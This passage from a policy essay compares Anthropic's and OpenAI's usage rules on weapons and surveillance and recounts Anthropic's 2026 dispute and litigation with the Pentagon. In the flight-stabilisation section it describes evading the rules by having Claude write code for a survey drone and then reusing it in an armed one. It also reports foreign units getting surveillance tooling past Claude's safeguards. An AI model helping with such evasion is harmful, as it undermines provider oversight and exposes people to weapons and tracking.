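| Ordering parts | Buys motors and bombs | Remote | Bombs forbidden, motors arguable | Bombs forbidden, motors arguable |
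| Flight stabilisation | Keeps the aircraft level | Intermediate | Arguable | Probably forbidden |
| Voice commands | Turns speech into instructions | Depends on the command | Forbidden if they operate the weapon, otherwise arguable | Arguable |
| Target recognition | Finds things to attack | Close | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Fire control | Aims and releases the bomb | Immediate | Forbidden | Forbidden |

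Both companies forbid the drone maker to order its bombs, OpenAI through its ban on procurement and Anthropic through a ban on acquiring explosive devices that covers even lawful purchases. If the drone carried a gun instead, OpenAI's ban would still apply, but Anthropic's ban on acquiring guns would cover only illegal purchases. Anthropic could argue that a clerk who buys guns for an assembly line is helping to "produce" weapons, which its first item forbids. The drone maker could answer that the item on illegal acquisition would be largely pointless if the first item already banned lawful purchases. The motors fit both versions of the aircraft, so an order for 500 of them doesn't show which version they are for.

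Flight stabilisation is less certain under either policy. OpenAI's word "development" seems to cover everything that goes into building a weapon, but the company could argue under Anthropic's clause that keeping a drone level isn't a weapons function. Anthropic's clause also doesn't settle whether permitted work can later become a breach. The company could have Claude write stabilisation code for the survey drone in March, then copy the file into the armed drone in June. Copying the file involves no new request to Claude, and Anthropic would be unlikely to find out.

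Both companies forbid target recognition under their standard terms. If the targets are people, Anthropic's ban on tracking people without their consent, which names "battlefield management", also applies. Under OpenAI's principles, targeting uses by approved government partners are "not categorically disallowed" but need heightened scrutiny if they automate substantial parts of the process. The army that buys the drone might therefore get permission for work that the drone maker's engineers may not do on an ordinary account.

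### The voice-command contest

The question of voice commands came up in practice in January 2026, when the Pentagon launched a contest with $100 million in prize money for software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. According to The Decoder, the contest was to run for six months in five phases under the Defense Innovation Unit and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new body within US Special Operations Command. DroneDJ (2026) reported that the early phases involved only code, while later ones covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and eventually "launch to termination".

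Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (13 February 2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two defence companies the Pentagon had selected to compete in the trial. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into instructions for the drones. It would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Those people were anonymous, but Bloomberg's later *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* cited a document that gave OpenAI's models the same translating role in a team led by Applied Intuition.

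OpenAI's policy at the time banned weapons development, procurement and use, as it does now. According to Shoker, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that any use of its open-source models in the trial would have to comply with that policy. She points out that this settles very little, because the policy could mean that a company supplying a voice tool for a kill chain is helping to build a weapon, or that the model is separate from the weapons system around it and only the rest of the system is a weapon. Shoker leans towards the first reading, arguing that these are called weapons systems and that the trigger is the part with the least AI in it.

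The case for treating the tool separately is stronger than she acknowledges. Armies use radios, maps and word processors, and few people would call a map a weapon because an officer uses it to plan an attack. A tool that processes the command "return to base" does the same thing on a farm drone as on an armed one.

Translation can still determine who gets hit. If a commander says "do not attack the second truck" and the model drops the word "not", the swarm could attack that truck. The team was also adapting the tool to this particular swarm, which makes it more like part of the swarm's controls than a general-purpose aid. OpenAI's clause bans weapons development without limiting the ban to parts that choose or strike targets, so if the swarm is armed, Shoker's reading fits the wording better. A company that wanted to allow such work could have written a clause like Anthropic's, which at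 least singles out weapons functions.

The voice tool might perform the same task in the contest's last phase as in the first, but by then its instructions could be going to drones on their way to a target. A provider that approved the first phase would have to review the use again before the last. If the team had downloaded an open model, OpenAI could object but could not switch the model off.

Google withdrew from the contest on 11 February, although its submission had been successful. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) cites records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review. SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI competed, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported that Anthropic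 also submitted a proposal while it was arguing with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Anthropic's usage policy applies to people who use its products, so it didn't prevent the company from entering.

### Whether a person decides to use force

Some providers also consider whether a person or the weapon itself decides to fire. This criterion concerns a weapon's autonomy rather than its parts. The US military has had a written policy on autonomy in weapons since 2012.

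Directive 3000.09, as quoted in Just Security, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The directive requires the military to design both kinds so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

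The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although many people read it that way. Horowitz (2025), who was the Pentagon official in charge of revising the directive, makes this point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* made the same point about the earlier version and added that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 text calls for realistic testing, clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and weapons that finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. Commanders can therefore exercise much of the required judgment before launch.

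OpenAI's principles take a similar approach, stating that appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action". But people do have to make informed decisions about the type of target, the operation's length and area, and the other constraints on the system. For example, a commander might send a swarm to attack tanks within a particular valley for one hour. OpenAI could accept this even if nobody approved each strike, provided the commander understood what the swarm was likely to do.

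Just Security describes a case that tests this approach. A brigade launches a swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that its scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered for cover by the time the drones arrive. According to the article, it is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. OpenAI's conditions seem to allow this if the commander set a target type, an area and a time limit. But the commander made a judgment about a column on an open road, and it may not hold for a single tank parked beside a farmhouse.

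The same weapon can also be autonomous in one army and semi-autonomous in another. Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius, a drone that can apparently carry out a whole mission by itself. According to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, cited by Just Security, an operator still makes the final decision to attack. That safeguard depends on how the army chooses to run the drone, so a company that supplied the recognition software could not tell from its code whether anyone would be asked before the drone attacked.

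The Pentagon decides how to apply the "appropriate" standard. The critics in Astral Codex Ten object that the Pentagon both wants to use the weapon and judges what is appropriate, and that it can also rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave their second point some support in June, when it ordered the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year.

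A Senate committee has tried to make the standard more definite in a draft defence bill it finished on 10 June 2026. The bill would require systems to allow human supervision, give operators a way to intervene or stop an attack, and keep records of how they selected targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Inspectors could check for a stop button and a log much more easily than for "appropriate" judgment, but they would still have to decide whether the operator had enough time to use the button.

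AI companies' contracts can depend on the directive's wording. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a term under which the military may not use its system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since the directive requires human judgment but not human approval of each attack, that term may rule out very few weapons. OpenAI also runs its models only in the cloud as a safeguard, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The Astral Codex Ten critics reply that a model in a data centre could steer a drone by remote link, as a human pilot does. That is true while the link works, but a weapon that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio would need a model on board, so OpenAI's cloud-only limit does exclude some of the most autonomous weapons.

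### Reliability and missile defence

Anthropic's objection to fully autonomous weapons is based on the technology's current reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. He defines fully autonomous weapons as those that take people "out of the loop entirely" and automate the selection and engagement of targets. He writes that these may prove critical too, but that today's frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

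Tests could answer this kind of objection, which is an advantage, but Amodei doesn't say how reliable a system would have to be, so outsiders can't tell when Anthropic would change its position. Shoker sees a deeper problem. She reads him as open to weapons that existing US policy would not allow, and says she hopes she has misunderstood him. Her comparison seems too harsh on Amodei, because the directive already permits autonomous weapons that pass senior review. But she is right that the company's limit could move as models improve.

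Amodei's position is also much more permissive than Anthropic's published policy. The policy bars all customers from developing targeting software, however closely a person supervises the weapon. A drone maker with an ordinary account therefore can't use Claude to build a partially autonomous drone's targeting system, even though Amodei considers such weapons vital. A government with its own contract might be able to.

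In *The Situation*, Benjamin Wittes (2026), editor of the legal publication Lawfare, supports Anthropic's right to set limits but finds the ones it has set unclear. He tests Amodei's position on missile defence by asking whether the company would really object to Claude running a more fully autonomous defence against drones and missiles. Such a system targets machines, so in one sense it isn't lethal, but he notes that debris from intercepted weapons regularly kills people on the ground.

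The reliability of an automated interceptor is hard to judge. One that mistakes an airliner for a missile could kill hundreds of people, but so could a human operator who takes ten seconds to approve a shot when the missile is five seconds away. It makes sense to compare the machine with a person working under the same time pressure, and a machine too unreliable to hunt soldiers in a town might still do better than that person.

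The rules differ on Wittes's case. Anthropic's standard policy forbids the work because it involves targeting and fire control. Amodei's objection may not apply if an operator watches the system and can stop it, since people are then not entirely out of the loop. Directive 3000.09 would waive senior review for a supervised system that protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles. OpenAI's principles would allow the system if people had set its targets and limits, but they also require human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". When 30 missiles arrive in a minute, the operator may be able to do little more than watch, and most of the meaningful judgment will have come earlier, from whoever decided when to switch the system on and what it could shoot at.

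## What counts as surveillance

The drone maker's survey aircraft photographs fields and the people working in them. Few would object if a farmer used a model to count the sheep in those pictures, but many would call it surveillance if he used the same pictures to work out which labourer takes the longest breaks.

In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI calls mass domestic surveillance one of its red lines. But "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in US surveillance law, as Wittes points out. Some of what the phrase naturally describes is legal and ordinary. The Pentagon may film everyone who walks up to its door and compare their faces with pictures of known terrorists, and Wittes knows of no law against filming road traffic from satellites or aeroplanes. Other kinds are plainly illegal, such as intercepting Americans'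 communications in bulk without a warrant for each person. A provider that bans mass surveillance therefore has to specify which kinds it means.

### What a definition has to settle

The most consequential choice is whether surveillance means gathering information, analysing it or both. According to the anonymous critics in Astral Codex Ten, US officials have used a narrow sense of "collect" to their advantage. The critics say an agency may not set out to gather Americans' communications in bulk, but it may keep those it picks up incidentally, for example while tapping an undersea cable for al-Qaeda messages, and then search them for a particular person. Officials use "collect" only for the search, so a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. If a provider banned only bulk "collection", its customer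 might use the word in the same way.

Surveillance can also be very large without being indiscriminate. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), US agencies collect the communications of a great many foreigners abroad, but they choose each target individually. Wittes calls this targeted surveillance, "though vast in scale". A definition that relies on the word "mass" therefore has to specify whether the word refers to the number of people watched or to the lack of a reason for choosing each one.

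A policy may protect only a country's citizens, everyone inside its borders, or anyone anywhere. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit over surveillance of Palestinians. A provider whose policy protected only its own country's citizens would not object to that kind of surveillance.

Surveillance can be open without people's consent. A camera on a pole is in plain view, but the people walking under it have not agreed to be recorded. Consent can also mean little, as when someone taps "accept" on a weather app that sells its users' location data. An agency can then buy a map of that person's movements that is as revealing as one it might have needed a court order to get.

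### Wittes's definition

In March 2026 Wittes considered several things Anthropic might mean by "mass surveillance," which its public statements had not defined. He thinks a ban on all surveillance that isn't directed at a particular person would be plainly too broad, because it would keep Claude from helping to guard a military base. He also argues that handling any very large set of data about people is, at some level, mass surveillance.

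Banning only unlawful surveillance would add nothing. The Pentagon was asking for all lawful uses, so it had already accepted that limit.

Another option is to let Claude help with communications surveillance only where Congress has authorised it by statute. That would allow work under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress has approved repeatedly and which may not target Americans or people in the US. It would exclude surveillance under Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence work. Wittes finds this option appealing but rejects it. The order also restricts collection against Americans, though under different rules, so the distinction between the two is less clear than it seems. The option also covers too little, because FISA mostly concerns communications. A government could build a huge DNA database or collect bank records in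 bulk without FISA applying.

Wittes would instead bar Claude from covert intelligence gathering that aims to collect bulk data on a large number of American nationals without a warrant or other legal process. The ban would cover satellite images and stolen databases as well as phone calls, even where the collection was legal, but it would not cover analysis. Wittes writes that Claude has no "exclusionary rule", the doctrine that keeps illegally obtained evidence out of American trials, and he doesn't think Anthropic should regulate how the government handles data it lawfully holds.

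Most of Wittes's definition is easier to apply than a bare ban on mass surveillance, because a reviewer can ask whether a warrant exists and roughly how many people the data covers. The weak part is the requirement that the surveillance be covert. Suppose a government put a face-recognising camera on every street corner for policing and announced it on television. Wittes presumes that open collection is acceptable only when its purpose is something other than intelligence, policing or defence, so that presumption wouldn't protect the cameras. But his final wording still wouldn't cover them, because they aren't secret.

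### Data that the government can buy

Leaving out analysis is a bigger problem, because AI may add most to the danger through analysis. The critics in Astral Codex Ten argue that a US agency can buy data from a company and, with few exceptions, do what it likes with it. The main exception they mention is certain phone location data, which the Supreme Court protected in 2018. That case concerned records that investigators obtained from phone companies by court order, so the ruling may not apply when an agency buys similar data from a broker. The critics are not lawyers, though they consulted an expert in national security law on parts of their argument.

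Until recently, the cost of analysing data by hand protected people whose data was for sale. No agency could read every text message sent in a month to find the ones about a particular dissident. It could search for the dissident's name, but people could leave the name out. An AI model can read all the messages and identify whom they are about even without a name, and critics suggest it could also give each citizen a "presumed loyalty" score.

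An agency doesn't need an AI model to buy the messages. Wittes's definition would probably cover a secret bulk purchase, since he includes data that the government acquires legally. But it would restrict the use of the model for buying the messages, where it is least useful, and still let the agency use it to read and score them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several operations in which models saved this kind of labour. An Iranian unit used Claude in an analysis of 155,216 tweets that picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. A Chinese religious affairs operation that once had many teams of analysts had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Much of the raw material was public posts and news, which nobody had to intercept. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and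 the operators were working for foreign governments, but an American agency with bought data would save much the same labour.

Wittes could reply that a ban on analysis would stop useful work. His examples are analyzing vaccination data and mapping where Americans live in an area the military is considering bombing. A provider can avoid most of that damage by treating aggregate data differently from data about named people. A military planner can keep bombs away from houses without knowing who lives in them.

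### Anthropic's ban on tracking

The surveillance clause in Anthropic's current policy bans targeting or tracking even one person without consent by monitoring such things as location, biometrics, online activities or associations. The word "mass" does not appear in it. The ban covers both live monitoring and "analysis of previously collected data", which includes bought data, and it protects people of every nationality. The clause is much broader than the limit on "surveillance of Americans en masse" that Anthropic described in its lawsuit against the government, in a passage that Wittes quotes.

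In 2024 Anthropic banned tracking a person's location, emotional state or communication, and didn't mention old data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns German product teams that searching stored logs or chat histories to track individuals now counts as surveillance, just as live tracking does. He advises companies to make sure they have consent or another legal basis for analysing individual employees' messages. Another legal basis may not be enough, because the exclusion from Anthropic's ban mentions only analysis or tracking "that individuals have agreed to". An employer that may lawfully read staff email without asking would still seem to need an employee's agreement before using Claude to track her.

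Anthropic also excludes aggregated or anonymised analysis, content moderation, authorised security research, journalism, and legal research and analysis by police or courts. These exclusions apply only if nobody uses the activities for purposes prohibited in the same section. Read literally, this condition cancels some of them. For example, a reporter who follows a minister's private jet is tracking someone's property without consent, which is prohibited, so the exclusion for journalism would protect only reporting that was already allowed. Anthropic presumably wants to stop people from using journalism as a cover, but a reviewer has to infer that.

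The policy is now looser in one respect. The 2024 version banned scoring people for trustworthiness or social behaviour, while the current one bans this only "without notification or their consent". A government that announced its loyalty scores might therefore comply with that rule, though it would still need consent for the monitoring used to produce them.

A separate item bans building or improving tools for prohibited surveillance. According to Anthropic, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build the state intelligence service a platform that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Claude helped design the software but did not analyse the dossiers the software produced. If the policy had banned only tracking, the consultant could have argued that Claude never tracked anybody. Requests to build tools seem harder to catch than requests to profile people. Claude refused explicit profiling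 requests from two Iranian units, but Anthropic's safeguards let through many of their requests for surveillance software, perhaps because such code often resembles ordinary database work.

### OpenAI's definition

OpenAI's principles for government partners use the word "mass" but don't define it. They describe domestic mass surveillance as mass surveillance, "as defined above", by a government of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction, but the earlier text in the principles only lists uses that OpenAI does not support. These are "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring", inferring identifiable people's sensitive traits and using them to disadvantage those people, retaliating against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and fabricating or manipulating evidence.

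Unlike Wittes's definition, the list covers analysis. It also protects foreigners living in the US, but not those abroad. The phrase "unauthorized or unconstrained" is unclear because OpenAI doesn't specify whether authorisation has to come from Congress, a court or the agency's own lawyers. If the lawyers' approval is enough, they could authorise a purchase of location data, and a rule to delete the data after five years might count as a constraint. The item on sensitive traits is more useful because it applies with or without authorisation. An agency that inferred people's politics from their messages and then denied them jobs would violate it, but one that kept the results on file for later might not.

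OpenAI (2026) added to the uncertainty by describing its ban on mass domestic surveillance in two ways in a letter to Amnesty International. The letter lists such surveillance among the severe kinds of illegal activity that the company prohibits. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, banning it adds nothing to a ban on breaking the law, which is the redundancy Wittes objected to. But the letter also describes it as a red line in the company's Pentagon agreement "in addition to" the ban on illegal activity, which implies that some lawful surveillance is prohibited too.

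OpenAI expects its principles to become clearer as it applies them to particular cases, much as judges develop the common law. Judges usually publish their decisions, but OpenAI promises only to share its precedents within the company.

### The definitions applied to five cases

The table covers Anthropic's standard terms and sets aside any special contract.

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Wittes |
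|---|---|---|---|
| Face-matching cameras at a military gate | Forbidden | Probably allowed | Allowed if the surveillance is open |
| Disease records | Allowed if aggregated or anonymised | Probably allowed | Allowed |
| Purchased location data | Forbidden for following individuals | Unclear | Analysis allowed, secret bulk purchase probably not |
| A bank's fraud screening | Allowed for account holders | Outside the definition | Outside the definition |
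| A police case summary | Allowed, with limits | Allowed | Allowed |

Anthropic lists facial recognition as an example of forbidden tracking, so its standard terms rule out the gate cameras. The base commander could put up a sign and argue that anyone who walks past it has agreed, but a delivery driver who has to enter for work has little choice. Under OpenAI's wording, matching faces at one gate against one watch list looks like authorised and constrained monitoring. Wittes's definition excludes cameras that visitors can see, although a visitor who sees a camera may not know it is matching faces.

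Counting vaccinations by district raises no concern under any of the three. Suppose the health agency then passes named records to immigration officers, who want a model to work out where the patients now live. Wittes's definition doesn't apply, since the government already holds the data and the model only analyses it. Anthropic's clause applies because the patients agreed only to a vaccination. Under OpenAI's principles, the answer depends largely on who authorised the transfer.

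Brokers can sell location data without names, and Anthropic permits anonymised analysis, so an agency could ask Claude which roads are busiest at eight in the morning. But a phone that spends every night at one address is easy to connect to its owner. If the agency asks who attended a protest, it breaks Anthropic's ban on tracking and probably also a ban on unmasking people to surveil them. OpenAI's principles clearly forbid the request if the agency wants to punish people for protesting, though an agency looking for witnesses to a stabbing at the protest would have a better argument.

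Banks continuously monitor their customers in bulk to detect fraud, and hardly anyone objects. Anthropic treats this monitoring as something account holders have agreed to. But the person receiving a payment may use another bank and have agreed to nothing. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to stop a bank from checking whether the payee is a known fraudster, so consent can't be the only reason for excluding fraud screening. OpenAI's and Wittes's definitions don't cover the bank because they concern governments.

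### Police work

Anthropic's 2024 policy banned "any official local, state or national law enforcement application" and then listed exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work, such as training, accounting and summarising documents, and for analysing data to find missing persons. Anthropic replaced this wording in September 2025, explaining that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to understand which uses it permitted. It said the new language did not change what it allowed or prohibited.

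Reporting from that month supports this, at least for surveillance. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models’ use*, cited two senior officials who said Anthropic had turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies. The company limited use by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because those agencies conduct surveillance, a position that had "long been in effect". The officials worried that Anthropic was using vague terms to interpret its rules broadly and enforcing them selectively for political reasons. Anthropic declined to comment. Albergotti contrasted its policy with OpenAI's ban at the time on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which implied that legal monitoring by police was allowed.

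Anthropic has changed the structure of the policy, though. The current text drops the blanket ban on police applications and instead lists forbidden uses, leaving the rest open. A police force that wants Claude to translate a road safety leaflet no longer has to argue that this is back-office work. The exception for missing persons is gone too. A missing person can't consent to having the police trace their phone, so a search that Anthropic expressly permitted in 2024 now looks like tracking without consent. A reviewer would probably want to allow the search but would have to justify it on grounds that aren't in the policy.

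The current policy also forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, charge, arrest or sentence. OpenAI's principles are more permissive. They allow a model to inform such decisions as long as people exercise appropriate judgment over them and remain accountable.

In immigration cases, Anthropic lets Claude recommend whether to grant someone asylum if a qualified person reviews the recommendation, but does not let it suggest whom to detain. Wittes concedes that his own definition would not stop ICE from using Claude to locate migrants, and he advises Anthropic not to do business with the agency. Anthropic's published ban on tracking already seems to forbid that use, but refusing ICE as a customer would be easier to enforce.

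Anthropic's current policy has no general ban on police summarising documents, so a detective who asks Claude to summarise a 400-page case file is mostly within the rules. But if the file includes six weeks of phone records and the detective asks for a timeline of the suspect's movements, he is using Claude to monitor a person's location through previously collected data, without that person's consent. If Claude ends the summary by naming the suspect's brother as a promising lead, it is suggesting a decision to investigate him. The exclusion for legal research and analysis would cover a memo on whether a court will admit the phone records, but probably not the timeline or the remark about the brother. The detective could ask for only the facts, but the order in which Claude presents them might still point to the brother.

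## Government customers and exceptions to the published policy

The detective's police force might not have to follow the standard terms. Providers sometimes write exceptions into a government customer's contract that allow uses the published policy forbids. For example, a ban on tracking people protects the public from stalkers, but tracking people is much of a counterintelligence agency's work, so a provider that wants the agency as a customer has to loosen the ban for that agency.

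### How a government gets an exception

Anthropic's Usage Policy allows the company to tailor its restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal powers. For example, a foreign intelligence service might get permission to analyse intercepted messages, a use that an agriculture ministry would find hard to justify.

OpenAI decides on exceptions case by case, and its July 2026 principles explain how it chooses partners. It expects to work with the United States and its allies, but holds that an alliance "is not enough on its own". It also considers how democratic the country is, how well it protects individual rights, how strong its oversight bodies are and how risky the deployment would be. The principles set no minimum standard for any of these, so a reviewer would have to weigh, for example, a monarchy's strategic value as the host of an American air base against its treatment of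 dissidents. OpenAI may narrow, suspend or end a partnership if the partner keeps acting against the principles.

A government with few checks on its power often has very broad legal powers, so it would do well on a test of those powers alone but badly on OpenAI's test. Anthropic can still refuse such a customer on other grounds, as it does with users in China.

A contract exception doesn't guarantee that the model will do the work it permits. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix this, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic trains separate models, called Claude Gov, for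 national security customers. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a parallel case, explains that ordinary versions of Claude may refuse to handle classified material.

The litigation also revealed much of what outsiders know about the exception Anthropic gave the Pentagon. The Pentagon mostly used Claude through intermediaries, which agreed to a version of the usage policy with a special addendum for government work. According to the Northern District of California, by January 2026 this version allowed analyzing foreign intelligence, conducting offensive cyber operations and "certain intelligence collection", which the judge's summary doesn't specify further. The cyber permission is a large exception because Anthropic's standard policy bans breaking into other people's computers. But the Pentagon's version always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

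### From the addendum to the ultimatum

These two restrictions seem to have caused little trouble for more than a year. While they were in force, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic told the court that, to its knowledge, the Pentagon never objected to the restrictions in this period.

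By Anthropic's account, that changed in September 2025, when the two sides were negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance laws didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

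The two sides also disagreed about how exceptions to those two restrictions would work. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role in the operational decision chain", which Anthropic denies making. The Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on the decision chain beyond its usage policies. Still, if the call was part of the offer, Michael had reason to dislike it, because an officer with five minutes to respond to an attack can't spend them waiting for a company to answer the phone. The parties could have avoided the call by agreeing on standing exceptions in advance,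 but they would have had to foresee the emergencies.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor around the same time about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post on the later appeal ruling, mentions media reports that the vendor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to the Northern District of California, the government's record didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability, the law or something else. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

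Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company's products from military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that one threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it. He refused on 26 February, but offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

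At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He also told Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The formal notices, issued under two laws, reached Anthropic on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

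### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress requires challenges under one of the laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The laws define a supply-chain risk in similar but not identical words.

| | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Section 4713, from a 2018 act on supply-chain security |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
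| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | Anthropic lost, 2 to 1, on 25 September 2026 |

In the August ruling, Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair hearing and gone beyond section 3252. By then the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic had a secret way into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press. Lin thought officials had undermined that argument too, by continuing to negotiate with Anthropic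 and discussing how to use its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work. She also set aside Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, which had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The disagreement over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

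The majority didn't require bad intent. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, reports in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the judges considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". It says they read "manipulate" as skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" as declining to grant or allow it.

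On that reading, a mapping company that blocks its software from displaying certain buildings could also be a supply-chain risk. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. Judges who defer heavily on national security will rarely overrule such findings. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority in this case accepted Hegseth's preference for a complete break over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

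Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 act as aimed at people who subvert products by deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic had argued from the act's history that Congress was thinking of Kaspersky, a Russian software company, and the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the threats Congress described in the act differ from the ones the majority found using a dictionary.

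The two results are compatible as readings of different statutes. One statute covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, which is far broader than the other's "adversary" who may "subvert" one. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

The courts' findings on free speech are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing a contract term. There is evidence for both in the main justification for the designations, a memorandum in which Michael complains about Anthropic's terms of service and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic's refusal is enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but not why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors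 from using it for purposes such as their own marketing. That broader order was before Lin, whereas the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed earlier rulings for the executive. Unless the court changes the result, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to use Claude and lets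 contractors use it for business unrelated to the military.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and published extracts the next day. The extracts allow the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", much the same phrase Anthropic had refused. OpenAI nevertheless claimed to have the same two red lines as Anthropic and a third, against automating high-stakes decisions such as "social credit" scores. It also said that it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms and that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

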